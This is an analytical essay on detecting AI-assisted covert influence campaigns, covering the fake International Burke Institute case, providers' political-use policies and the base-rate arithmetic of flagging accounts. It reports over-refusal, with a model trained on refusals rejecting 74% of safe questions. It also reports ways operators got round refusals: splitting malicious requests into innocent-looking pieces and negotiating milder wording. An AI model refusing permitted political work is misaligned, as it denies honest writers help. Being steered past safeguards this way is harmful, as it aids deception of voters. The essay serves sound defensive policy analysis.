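The supposed think tank in OpenAI's August 2026 case is called the International Burke Institute. It describes itself as an "expert community" in Israel, and its main product is an index that it says measures how sovereign each country is. OpenAI came across the institute while investigating social media posts that users had generated with ChatGPT.

Two of those users worked on the same Telegram channel, "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. One wrote German posts for it. The other made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including this one, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. Both users also produced material about the Institute, which makes it much more likely that they were colleagues. The Telegram link alone would be weaker evidence, because a freelance designer might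 make a logo for a stranger, and a Russian reader might want a summary of a German channel.

The posts led OpenAI to the Institute's website. ChatGPT had not written the articles there, so investigators had no prompts to read and had to check the articles as outside researchers would. They examined a sample of 36 articles linked to the Institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One was a migration paper from the Migration Policy Institute in the United States. The website credited it to Kate Howell and showed her photograph, but Howell is a professor of food science in Australia.

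One of the paper's real authors is Kate Hooper, so a careless person or program might have confused the two. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the website credited Hooper after OpenAI published its findings. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the list of experts, which included people who had died before the Institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whose work appeared on the site, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with it.

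Others found the same thing. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that the Institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the Institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, reports asking Radim Polčák, a vice rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, who said he had "nothing to do with them".

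The index itself is less obviously propaganda. OpenAI says it praises Russia and denigrates Western countries, but Šlerka reports that it ranks the United States first, Switzerland third and Russia fourth. The hostility is clearer in the accompanying reports. One describes France as a safe that its president has opened and is selling off in parts, though an outspoken French nationalist could write much the same.

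This evidence shows that the website misled its readers about who was involved, but not that the operators in Russia ran it. OpenAI applied the words "very likely" to the origin of the ChatGPT accounts. It also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the Institute at conferences and in article submissions. It said it could not determine how those people, the Institute and the operators in Russia were related. The operators may have created the Institute and recruited the people in Israel, with or without telling them the truth, or somebody else may have created it and hired the operators to advertise it.

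Meta goes further than OpenAI. After reviewing OpenAI's information, it found a network on its own services and removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertising, paid for mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta found links to people in Russia and describes creating the fake think tank as the operation's central tactic.

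OpenAI told Meta where to look, so Meta's finding is not an independent discovery. But Meta could check things that OpenAI could not, including who paid for the adverts. It also found invented analysts with AI-generated photographs and videos, and fabricated research papers on genuine academic websites. Meta does not explain how it determined that the people behind the accounts had also created the Institute.

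Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* cites a Der Spiegel report that online evidence links the Institute to Dor Moriah, a charity run by Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian backgrounds. The charity has alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry, and neither organisation answered the magazine's questions. Šlerka points to leaked documents showing that the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm, had planned influence operations as early as 2024. The documents make the firm a plausible suspect, but they do not prove that it opened a particular website in 2025.

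The Institute denies the accusations. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it "strongly rejects" an article in Le Monde that drew on OpenAI's findings and called the Institute a "real-fake Israeli think tank". It says that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps an open library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". It also says it chose Israel as a natural setting for independent thought. In another part of the statement, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, the Institute argues that third parties' use of its name or publications is not in itself evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose".

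That last argument is sound. Sharing articles from a real newspaper would not show that Russian operators owned it. The Institute's description of its library might also explain why so many of the articles came from elsewhere. But the Institute credited a migration paper to a food scientist, which is inconsistent with full attribution, and its statement does not address UNICEF's denial. So the statement is a reasonable response to the claim that Russians control the Institute, at least where that claim rests on the ChatGPT posts, but a poor response to the evidence that the Institute deceived its readers.

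Contracts or payment records for the website would help settle who controls it. The Institute could also name the person in charge. Brandt notes that the Institute's website lists no founder or leader, and that nobody signed the statement.

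## Telling covert campaigns from legitimate advocacy

Suppose investigators have proved that Ana and Tomas work in the same office, that they wrote every comment about the cable, and that a client paid for the comments. All of this could also be true of an honest public relations agency. Parties, charities and trade unions employ writers to draft messages for others to deliver, and many of those writers now use AI models.

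Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports figures based on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.002% included requests that broke the company's election rules, or roughly one for every 2,900 political conversations. A provider that treated political persuasion as suspicious would mostly suspect students, voters and professional writers.

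### What the providers forbid

OpenAI bans a lot of honest political work. Its *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", as well as deceit and impersonation. (Demobilization means discouraging people from voting.) *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A party may not have ChatGPT write tailored emails to voters, even if the party signs them and a staff member checks each one. It may use ChatGPT for internal memos, research and speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it restricts campaigning to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

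Anthropic once had similar blanket rules on lobbying and campaign content. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users said these rules also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, and the company narrowed them to deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, no longer contains a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting".

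It contains a new section on deceptive campaigns. Users may not invent people or organisations to mislead an audience about where a message comes from or "how widely a view is held". They also may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content" that they hope will influence public opinion or officials.

Google's rules also depend on deception. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids impersonating someone without explicit disclosure "in order to deceive". Search Engine Journal reports that Google also prohibits misrepresenting where content came from, but may make exceptions for educational, artistic, journalistic and scientific work.

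OpenAI and Anthropic differ most over campaigns that are open about who is behind them:

| What the user wants | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for a candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed |
| Thousands of emails in a party's own name | Forbidden | Allowed, unless they are automated and hide it |
| A different message for each voter | Forbidden | No specific ban since November |
| Letters from invented voters | Forbidden | Forbidden |
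| Fake customer reviews | Forbidden as deceit | Forbidden by name |

Breaking a provider's rules is poor evidence of a covert campaign. Suppose the town holds a referendum on the cable. The fishing association's press officer, who wants ten comments for real members to sign, would then be asking for material against a ballot measure, and OpenAI doesn't allow campaigns to create comments. The marketing agency would be breaking the same rule, so banning both wouldn't show that either had deceived anyone. Without a referendum, the comments would fall outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning, though they might count as lobbying the council.

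### The gray zone

Many of OpenAI's examples of the "gray zone", where only the context shows whether a request is innocent or abusive, come from hacking. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes Russian-speaking criminals who could not get ChatGPT to write openly malicious code, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces that they probably assembled elsewhere. An influence operator can split up work in the same way, requesting a biography, a slogan and a German translation on different days. OpenAI responds by looking for patterns of behaviour across interactions instead of judging each one in isolation.

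Reading more of a user's prompts helps when the reviewer is missing a fact, such as whether forty comments are for a novel or for Facebook. But two reviewers could know everything about a charity that conceals its donors and still disagree about whether it should. To settle that, they need a rule about which kinds of concealment are acceptable, and there are several candidates.

### Four possible tests

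The simplest test is to ask whether a real person or organisation stands behind the message. A fisherman's comment is evidence of local opinion only if a real fisherman holds that opinion. Someone who signs a statement also takes responsibility for it and can answer questions, whoever drafted the words. But real people can serve an interest that is hidden from their readers and sometimes from themselves. The Latin American researchers in the Dark Clark case were real people who wrote their own articles, so they would pass this test, although Russian operatives apparently ran their think tank under a false name.

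Another approach is to ask whether the audience is wrong about something material, meaning something that would change how it judged the message. This comes closest to what makes an operation covert, and it excludes harmless secrets such as a speechwriter's name. But audiences sometimes care about things they have no fair claim to know. If readers would dismiss the Russian émigré who hides his nationality to avoid hostile replies, then his nationality is material, and he fails the test for giving his own opinion in good English. A reviewer could instead ask what readers have a fair claim to know. That gives a better answer, but it requires a moral judgement as well as a guess about readers.

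Reviewers could also look for a single author behind voices that appear independent. Ten strangers who reach the same conclusion are more persuasive than one person who repeats it ten times, and an AI provider can often see that one account wrote all ten comments. This test identifies the problem with the French agency's 70 news sites better than a rule about automation would, because a publisher can let Claude write its articles but can't present its sites as unrelated newsrooms. Rijo notes that Anthropic no longer treats automatically generated news as a high-risk use that requires human review and a statement that AI was involved.

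However, people who agree with each other also share words. If union members all posted their union's slogan, the test would count them as a covert campaign because the slogan has a single author. The test would also miss the operator who copied an Iranian activist's Telegram account, because that deception needed only one persona.

The last possible test is whether the law requires disclosure. Legislatures publish their rules in advance, and voters have more say over them than over a company's terms of use. A provider that followed the law would not have to decide what a charity in Nairobi owes its readers. Yet the rules differ between countries and tend to lag behind new techniques, so an agency with twelve invented residents might pass in a country with no disclosure law. Some governments also use the rules against critics. Russia requires people it designates as "foreign agents" to label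 what they publish, and an exiled journalist who leaves out the label would fail this test.

Material deception is the best general rule of the four. The questions about real speakers and shared authorship mainly help establish whether it has happened. The law can show what a society expects people to disclose, though a provider shouldn't assume that every lawful omission is honest or that every unlawful one is covert. Cases like the émigré's also require asking whether the concealment protects someone from harm.

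### Speaking in someone else's words

Writing a speech for a minister is clearly legitimate, because the minister adopts the speech by reading it out and will have to defend it. OpenAI expressly allows this kind of work. Ghost-writing becomes deceptive when the speaker isn't who the audience thinks. The testimony that the UAE-linked operator prepared for the United Nations was objectionable because it used a Sudanese organisation's identity to make two speakers look independent, not because they had help with the wording.

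A party's message sheet, which lists the arguments its politicians should repeat that week, looks more suspicious under the test of shared authorship. Five politicians may use the same phrase about energy bills on five programmes, but viewers know that they belong to the same party and expect them to agree. If the party gave the sheet to activists who rang a radio station posing as undecided voters, listeners would be interested in the callers because of a false belief that they were undecided. The sheet might be word for word the same in both cases, so a provider that saw only the request for it could not tell the two plans apart.

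Template letters are harder to classify. A charity puts a letter on its website, and 500 supporters sign it and send it to their legislators. The supporters are real and presumably mean what the letter says. Their legislators will notice that the letters are identical and correctly conclude that 500 people cared enough to send a prewritten letter.

The charity can use a language model to produce 500 differently worded letters. Legislators may then think that constituents wrote the letters themselves, and they reasonably take effort as a sign of how strongly people feel. This deceives them about something material, though it is a much smaller deception than inventing the constituents. Anthropic forbade automated messages to public officials at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". The rule might cover the 500 letters but probably not a single template that supporters send themselves.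 The charity could avoid the problem by asking supporters to add their own reasons, or by adding a line saying it helped with the letter.

### Hiding for protection

An Iranian dissident who posts under an obvious pseudonym and connects through a VPN is concealing her identity and location, but her readers can tell that she is hiding who she is. People like her face real danger. Anthropic describes a Chinese police academy student who had Claude name ten private citizens as targets for "control", which covered interrogating people and closely watching their movements and communications.

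She may need to mislead her readers as well as withhold her name, for instance by claiming to live in Isfahan when she lives in Tehran. Readers who relied on her as a witness to a protest in Isfahan would have reason to complain, but those who only read her opinion of the government would not.

The need to hide from the police doesn't justify creating twelve pseudonyms that agree with each other. One false name hides the writer, and the other eleven make her opinion look more popular than it is. She might keep spare accounts in case the authorities get one closed, but those accounts don't need to praise her posts. Similarly, supporters of the Mojahedin, an exile movement, may have good reason to fear the Iranian state, but that doesn't explain why an operator had to pose as another activist and talk to his contacts.

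The dissident would break Anthropic's rules by using Claude from Tehran, whatever she wrote, just as the Iranian propaganda officials did. The company could ban her for that without considering whether she had deceived anybody. It should then record the ban as enforcement of its regional restrictions, because it would be false to report it as a disrupted influence operation.

A charity that keeps its donors anonymous conceals who funds it, but it still publishes under its own name and answers for what it says. Some donors want anonymity out of modesty, and others fear harassment or don't want to be solicited by other charities. Read literally, though, Anthropic's ban on concealing sponsorship might apply when the charity tells Claude to leave a donor out of an article about fishing rights.

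The rule makes more sense if a sponsor is someone who commissions or pays for a particular message. A person who gives £50 a month to a marine charity has not commissioned its article about the cable. If the gas ministry paid for the charity's entire campaign and approved the text, it would be the sponsor even if the paperwork called its payment a donation. Large donors who never ask for anything, but whose views the staff know well, fall between those cases. It is not obvious when such a donor becomes a sponsor, and a provider will rarely have the charity's accounts. The provider would need evidence that a donor controlled the message, such as the donor's edits in an uploaded draft, before it treated leaving out the donor's name as covert.

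### Making propaganda for another purpose

Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on fake personas, but someone writing a novel about propagandists discloses that it is fiction when they publish it, and the provider sees only the draft. A user could post a chapter of forty angry comments about a cable straight to Facebook. The rest of the manuscript is the best evidence that they won't, so a novelist who uses the model for a whole book is easier to clear than one who asks for a single scene.

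Researchers who create test data have no audience to deceive. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, for example, kept their fake channels where no Telegram user would come across them. Anthropic bans tools "designed to facilitate" deceptive campaigns. Software that generates personas to test a detector has a different purpose, so it should be acceptable. A cautious university could still worry about the wording, because Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns has no exemption for research, although its section on surveillance exempts authorised security research.

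If the researchers put their personas on a live forum, they would be deceiving the people who replied, despite the scientific purpose. They might be able to justify this to an ethics committee, and a provider would be right to ask for evidence of approval before helping.

### A broadcaster that names itself

A Russian state channel's reports about Ukraine may be false or cruel, but viewers can discount them because the channel's name is on the screen. Under every test except the legal one, an open state broadcaster like this is not running a covert campaign. The legal answer depends on the country. The United States, for example, requires some agents of foreign governments to register and label their material.

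Anthropic removed a user employed by a Russian state broadcaster to write headlines and captions, along with three other users who worked for Russian state media. It may have had good reasons. It reports that the users tried to conceal their identities, and it describes some of the outlets as sanctioned. Spreading falsehoods also breaks its rules, even when the speaker uses their real name. But a user who hides their identity from Anthropic may not be hiding it from viewers, and breaching sanctions is a different offence from covert influence.

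If an employee of the BBC World Service, which also receives government money, asked for the same captions, Anthropic would presumably allow it. Anthropic could justify treating the Russian channel differently by pointing to sanctions, false claims or the BBC's editorial independence, but not by saying that the channel's ordinary broadcasts were covert.

### Paid influencers and a domestic sponsor

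In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on a campaign that had tried to recruit her. The details here come from Obsolete, a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video amplifying the message that China's technological rise is a threat, on behalf of the nonprofit Build American AI. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Build American AI's sister organisation, Leading the Future, is a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections) funded by the AI industry.

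Suppose an influencer takes the money, reads out the message and doesn't mention who paid. The influencer is a real person and may believe every word. This may also be legal. American consumer rules require influencers to disclose payments for promoting products, but they cover paid opinions about public policy much less clearly, and Obsolete calls this field "loosely regulated". Followers would still want to know that a group tied to American AI companies, which compete with Chinese ones, paid $5,000 for a friendly warning about Chinese technology.

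The sponsor's best defence, that advocacy groups have always hired spokespeople and that donors are entitled to privacy, justifies withholding the donors' names but not the group's. An influencer could say "Build American AI paid for this video" without naming a single donor. Few viewers would know from the name that the group has links to the industry, but they could look it up. Leaving out this disclosure protects nobody from harm, so the omission deceives followers in a way that the charity's silence about a £50 donation does not.

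An agency that asked Claude for such scripts and told it to hide the sponsor would probably break Anthropic's rules, even if the payments were lawful. OpenAI's rules are less clear. A video about Chinese AI doesn't support a candidate, party or ballot measure, so it isn't campaigning by OpenAI's definition, though it might count as deceit. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also mentions a ban on "deception about the origin of AI-generated content", but that could refer to hiding the use of AI rather than hiding who paid.

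It can be hard to tell who is responsible for deception on behalf of groups like these. The week before the WIRED article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a third-party vendor had used the platform "without our knowledge", and said it had ended the arrangement. This reply concerned the fake journalists, not the payments to influencers. If it is true, the contractor's prompts would have given a provider good evidence against the contractor but very little against the client.

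Obsolete also reports that Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts on opposite sides of the debate, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second used the kind of violent language that people had blamed for attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the group or its contractors ran both accounts, this would be much worse than an unlabelled video, because readers would have taken "John Doomer" for a real opponent of AI and might have thought less of actual opponents. As with a suspected Russian operation, the link needs stronger evidence than a resemblance between accounts.

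OpenAI is in an awkward position. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, whose sister organisation is paying Americans to warn about China. OpenAI says that he gave the money in a personal capacity and that it neither funds nor directs the group, but Obsolete doubts that the separation means much. OpenAI has also published a detailed account of Chinese operators who posed as Americans to criticise data centres. The Chinese operation was more deceptive than the sister organisation's campaign, because its speakers did not exist, but readers have reason to ask whether OpenAI would investigate an equally deceptive campaign on the industry's side as thoroughly.

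### Fifty tweets for a minister, fifty for a shop

In Anthropic's Kenyan case, which it calls GTG-54004, one person used the same instructions for political and commercial deception, so the two can be compared unusually directly. Anthropic found the account through the tip from OpenAI. The user supplied a topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 tweets, each with a character count. In several sessions, Claude added a button that copied the whole batch. Often the user had already drafted the tweets and only wanted Claude to make them sound more human.

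Many of the tweets praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices, and carried hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election, and attacked the politicians Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta. The user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comments rather than a coordinated campaign.

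Anthropic found accounts on X that amplified the material about Wandayi, and it judged the accounts to be fake. It put the campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale because the posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. It found no evidence that the government was involved. The political content of the tweets made a link to the ruling coalition plausible, but Anthropic could not identify the organisation responsible.

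The same user produced ordinary-looking tweets for Kenyan shops and brands under the name "Elkins Marketer". Anthropic says this fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to promote a narrative.

The task alone doesn't make either use deceptive. Many Kenyans were no doubt pleased with their electricity bills, and the minister's office could have published 50 cheerful posts about them under its own name, just as a shop could for its kettles. The instruction to make the political posts look uncoordinated turns them into a false picture of public opinion. The retail tweets were just as deceptive if they appeared on accounts posing as satisfied customers, but they were ordinary adverts if they appeared on the shop's own account. Anthropic doesn't report who posted them.

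If both sets appeared on fake accounts, they differ mainly in the harm they could do. A shopper who believes a false recommendation may waste some money on a bad kettle. A false impression of what voters think can affect an election, and with it the lives of people who never saw the tweets. Politicians may also change their positions because they think public opinion has changed. Providers therefore have good reason to investigate political deception first, but not to ignore commercial deception. The law may even be stricter about the commercial kind, since the United States and the European Union both forbid fake reviews.

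Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a new section of the company's present rules that covers deception "whether political or commercial" and brings together prohibitions previously scattered across several sections. Enforcement may still differ between the two kinds. A user who only wrote tweets for shops might not have prompted a tip from OpenAI or a place in a report on influence operations.

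### Foreign, domestic and commercial actors

The written rules mostly treat foreign and domestic campaigns alike. OpenAI bans "foreign or domestic" election interference, and Anthropic's new section doesn't mention nationality. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report include operations by private firms and foreign governments, as well as two domestic campaigns, in Kenya and Bangladesh. None was an American campaign aimed at Americans, so the report doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a well-connected political consultancy in Washington. This absence doesn't prove bias, because Anthropic picked the cases for being notable and new.

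The townspeople who read an invented fisherman's comment about the cable are equally deceived whether a foreign gas ministry or a domestic power company paid for it. There are still respectable arguments for being stricter with foreign governments, based on the harm and the chances of putting it right. Voters can punish a domestic party that deceives them, and a court can order it to hand over documents, but neither can do much about a ministry abroad. Many countries also forbid foreign money in their elections.

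The providers also reserve the right to treat some governments differently. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI can approve exceptions for national security and intelligence work. Neither policy specifies whether such an exception could cover covert influence abroad. If it could, a provider might ban one government's operator for requesting 300 fake influencers but allow the same request from another government's operator.

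A provider could test its consistency fairly easily by making copies of the Kenyan prompts that keep the instruction about spontaneity but praise an opposition politician, a French energy minister, an American senator or a brand of kettle. Different reviewers would each judge one version without knowing about the others. Some differences in their decisions would be defensible, such as giving the kettle prompts a lower priority. But if they banned the user who praised the opposition politician and not the one who praised the minister, the provider would know that its reviewers were judging the politics rather than the deception.

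## Setting a threshold and choosing a response

Even reviewers who judged only the deception, not the politics, would sometimes accuse the wrong people. How often they did so would depend on the quality of their evidence and on how rare covert operators are among the users they examine. A provider must decide how much certainty each response needs, since questioning a user does far less damage than banning or publicly accusing them.

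### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to covert operations, a base rate of one in 10,000. Suppose also that its software flags accounts with instructions to hide the writer's nationality, which appear in 90% of the covert accounts and 1% of the others. The software would flag 900 covert accounts and 99,990 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a covert operation.

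The provider could wait for more evidence. Suppose that 80% of covert accounts and 1% of innocent ones connect through a VPN from a blocked country, and that 70% and 5% ask for fixed batches of short posts. If the signs are independent, an innocent user who shows one of them is no more likely than any other innocent user to show the next. All but the last row of this table assume independence:

| Signs the account shows | Covert accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that are covert |
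|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden nationality | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Hidden nationality and VPN | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| All three | 504 | 50 | 91% |
| Hidden nationality and VPN, if half the innocent accounts with the first sign also have the second | 720 | 49,995 | 1.4% |

Working with odds is quicker. Before any evidence, the odds that an account is covert are 1 to 9,999. Each sign multiplies those odds by the share of covert accounts that show it, divided by the share of innocent accounts that do. The three signs multiply the odds by 90, 80 and 14, to about 10 to 1 that the account is covert.

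The last row accounts for people like the dissident in Tehran. She needs a VPN to reach the model, and she may well ask it to hide where she is from, so her fear of the police explains both signs. If half the innocent accounts with the first sign are like hers, the VPN multiplies the odds that an account is covert by only 1.6 instead of 80. Only 17% of accounts with all three signs would then be covert, even if the third sign were independent.

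A provider can find out which row applies to it by investigating a random sample of accounts that showed both signs. Among 500 such accounts, it would expect about 210 to be covert under independence and about seven in the dissidents' case, so even a small sample could be enough to distinguish the two.

The base rate is harder to establish. If only 100 of the 10 million accounts were covert, an account with all three signs would be as likely to be innocent as covert. Known cases suggest that operations are very rare, though nobody knows how many AI companies have missed. Eight of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report used 41 accounts in total (the company gives no number for the ninth), but Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable. OpenAI reported just over 40 networks of every kind, including scammers and hackers, between February 2024 and October 2025.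 For comparison, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the European Union alone.

A provider that automatically banned every account with the first sign would ban 111 innocent users for each covert account. Waiting for all three signs would still ban 50 innocent users, probably those whose work most resembles an operator's. It would also miss 496 of the 1,000 covert accounts. This may matter less than it seems, because an investigator who finds one of an operator's 29 accounts has a good chance of finding the others.

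Human reviewers can check flagged accounts, but review is expensive and reviewers make mistakes too. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 100,890 accounts with the first sign would take about ten people a year. If reviewers wrongly banned one innocent user in fifty, they would still ban 2,000 innocent users. They will do much better if they look for new evidence, such as a published post or a real association's records, instead of rereading the instruction that triggered the flag.

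Tips help because they raise the base rate. Suppose another company sends the provider a list of accounts, and one in ten is covert. The first sign alone would then raise the probability to 91%, as high as all three signs did for the whole user base. This may be part of why outside tips started several of the published investigations.

### Published error rates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a false-positive rate for detecting covert influence in its disruption reports, on its transparency pages or in the written parts of its EU reports. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible error, but the only accuracy figure there is a 42% improvement on an internal test, which doesn't measure how often the system is wrong. The EU also requires standard data tables, and according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*,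 these must include accuracy indicators for automated moderation.

The best published figures for a classifier on real traffic come from one that blocks requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Most of those refusals are probably mistakes, since very few people ask a chatbot for help with weapons. If a classifier for political deception did equally well and its mistakes were random, a user who sent 200 messages would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one false flag. Political deception is also harder to recognise than a dangerous recipe, because whether a comment is deceptive depends on who publishes it.

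Two features of this work would also apply to detecting influence operations. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that reads both the user's and the model's sides of a conversation. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful attempts to get around the safeguards by more than half, which suggests that a provider should read both instructions and outputs if it can. It also increased computing costs by 50%, so Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheaper classifier can produce more false positives because its flags only trigger a closer check by the second classifier, which the user never notices.

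Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of Claude models on 300 harmful election-related prompts and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 appropriately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. However, a perfect score on 300 legitimate prompts is statistically compatible with a true error rate of almost 1%, and a 1% rate produced 99,990 false flags in the example. In simulated conversations that built up an influence operation step by step, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. Both tests measured how the models responded to requests, not how well they could decide whether an account belongs to an operation.

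Training a model to refuse political manipulation can easily make it refuse safe requests too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of refusals. The share of manipulative political requests it refused rose from 9% to 85%. But it also refused 74% of the questions in a standard test of over-refusal, up from 2%. Those questions are safe but contain words or topics that sound dangerous.

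The researchers had more success training the model on pairs of prompts on the same topic, one manipulative and one harmless. In tests on 1,539 pairs from a different source, this training cut wrongful refusals of the harmless prompts from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals of the manipulative ones fell only from 92% to 88%. A 4% error rate would be far too high for screening a whole user base, but these harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, and ordinary requests for recipes or homework help would cause fewer errors. A provider could build similar pairs from requests like those of the fishing association's press officer and the marketing agency.

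A model can also be unhelpful with political requests without refusing them. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked models to argue for and against paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism. A language model scored how helpful each answer was. On average, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 79%, GPT-5.5 76%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% and Grok 4.3 72%. Both hedging and refusal lower these scores, so they don't show how often a model turned an honest user away. Models released since then may do better.

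An average can hide a bias against one side. When Phan and colleagues asked for attacks on two religions, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. If the software that flags accounts had a similar bias, a provider would investigate one side's campaigners more often than the other's, even if both behaved the same way. The bias could also depend on the language of the request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a way to test this using first-person requests in English, Chinese and French about lawful, nonviolent political activity. A provider should run a similar test before relying on a detector that will also screen dissidents.

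### How sure to be before acting

The right threshold depends on what the provider plans to do. Let B be the good done by acting against a covert operator, and C the harm done by treating an innocent user the same way. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the account is covert exceeds C / (B + C). If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a correct ban does good, the provider should be at least 90% sure before banning. If asking the user a question does a hundred times as much good when the account is covert as it does harm when the user is innocent, 1% is enough. Nobody can measure B and C precisely, but rough estimates are enough to show that different responses need different thresholds.

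| Response | Evidence it should require | Cost of a mistake | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, but add a disclosure | One constraint that might mislead readers | An unwanted line in a draft | Yes, easily |
| Refuse | A request that is deceptive on its most likely reading | An honest writer loses some help | Yes, once the user explains |
| Watch the account | Several signs with no shared innocent cause | A stranger reads private work | No |
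| Restrict some uses | The same, plus signs that publication is near | Delay, perhaps past a deadline | Mostly |
| Ban | Clear deception in the account as a whole, confirmed by a person | Lost access to work and tools | Partly |
| Tell other platforms | Enough for a ban, plus details specific to the operation | Bans by companies that never saw the prompts | Only if they all act on a correction |
| Tell authorities | Strong evidence of a serious crime or danger | Investigation or arrest | Often not |
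| Name the actor publicly | Confirmation from outside the account | A damaged reputation | Rarely |

A model asked to write ten comments in the voices of fishermen could add a line naming the client, or it could ask who will sign them. The press officer could answer in a few words. The agency would probably lie or delete the line, but if Ana told the model to remove the client's name, the provider would have better evidence than before. Disclosing that AI was used is less useful here. OpenAI's invisible watermarks can show that AI made a picture, but not that a gas ministry paid for it. OpenAI also now turns requests for pictures of election interference into cartoons, so that nobody mistakes them for photographs.

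Refusals do little harm to honest users, but they don't always stop an operator. After Claude refused, for instance, the people behind the Malaysian platform negotiated milder wording and kept building. Refusals may matter more as models start running whole campaigns. In the April tests, Anthropic asked its models to plan and run influence operations without human help. With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task, but Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half when tested without them.

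Banning an account early can prevent a provider from getting more evidence. If OpenAI had banned the user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi as soon as ChatGPT refused to help, it would not have received the status report that, two weeks later, led it to the campaign. But a provider that leaves an account open to watch it may be helping the operation. It should decide in advance what it hopes to learn and when it will stop watching, especially if an election is near.

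Restrictions are a useful middle option, and OpenAI already uses them in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. Its *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that this kind of monitoring may affect legitimate security work and invites researchers who need fewer restrictions to apply for special access. A provider could likewise pause an account's bulk political posts without restricting its other work, and let campaign staff and public relations agencies apply for verified status. However, the dissident could not safely apply, and a well-prepared front organisation might be accepted.

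A provider can ban more than the account that sent the prompts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, says that the company may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. In several influence cases, Anthropic removed the organisation behind the activity as well as the account. Removing the organisation makes sense if it exists to run fake residents. But if Ana and Tomas worked in a small part of a large agency, it would also cut off colleagues who write honest adverts, so the provider should have evidence about the organisation as well as the two of them.

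When a provider warns other platforms, it should include only details that are unlikely to match innocent people. A website the operators registered is better than a prompt template. The provider should also keep a record of whom it warned, so that it can send them a correction if it was wrong.

Reporting to authorities requires a much higher threshold, even apart from any legal limits. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and a false comment about a cable falls far short of that. The choice of authority also matters. A report to the Kenyan government about the tweets praising its energy minister might have reached people who benefited from them. A mistaken report about a dissident could put her in prison.

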